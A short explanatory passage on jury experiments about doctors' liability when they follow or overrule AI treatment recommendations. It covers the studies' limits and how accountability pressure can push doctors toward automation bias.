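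Participants in these experiments mostly judged doctors modestly more favorably for deferring to the AI. Agreeing with the AI helped doctors most when it recommended standard care, and overruling it looked worst when it turned out to have been right. None of the results suggests that doctors would gain legal protection by routinely overruling an AI.

In practice, the incentive is less one-sided, because all of these cases begin with an injured patient. A doctor who correctly rejects a dangerous dose prevents the injury, so there is usually no lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues similarly argue that a doctor who is confident the AI is wrong should give more weight to the likely harm than to how a jury might see the decision.

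Real juries also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, but these participants did neither. The experiments asked people to judge only the doctor, so they can't show whether jurors would blame the hospital or the software company more if given the choice. This leaves the idea of moral crumple zones largely untested. The questions were also about reasonable care and liability, not moral blame.

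People can become more careful when they expect to answer for a decision. In the earlier flight-simulator experiments, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may therefore improve safety if people answer for how well they decide. But a doctor who mainly fears having to explain why they disagreed with the software has a reason to agree with it, even when it is wrong.
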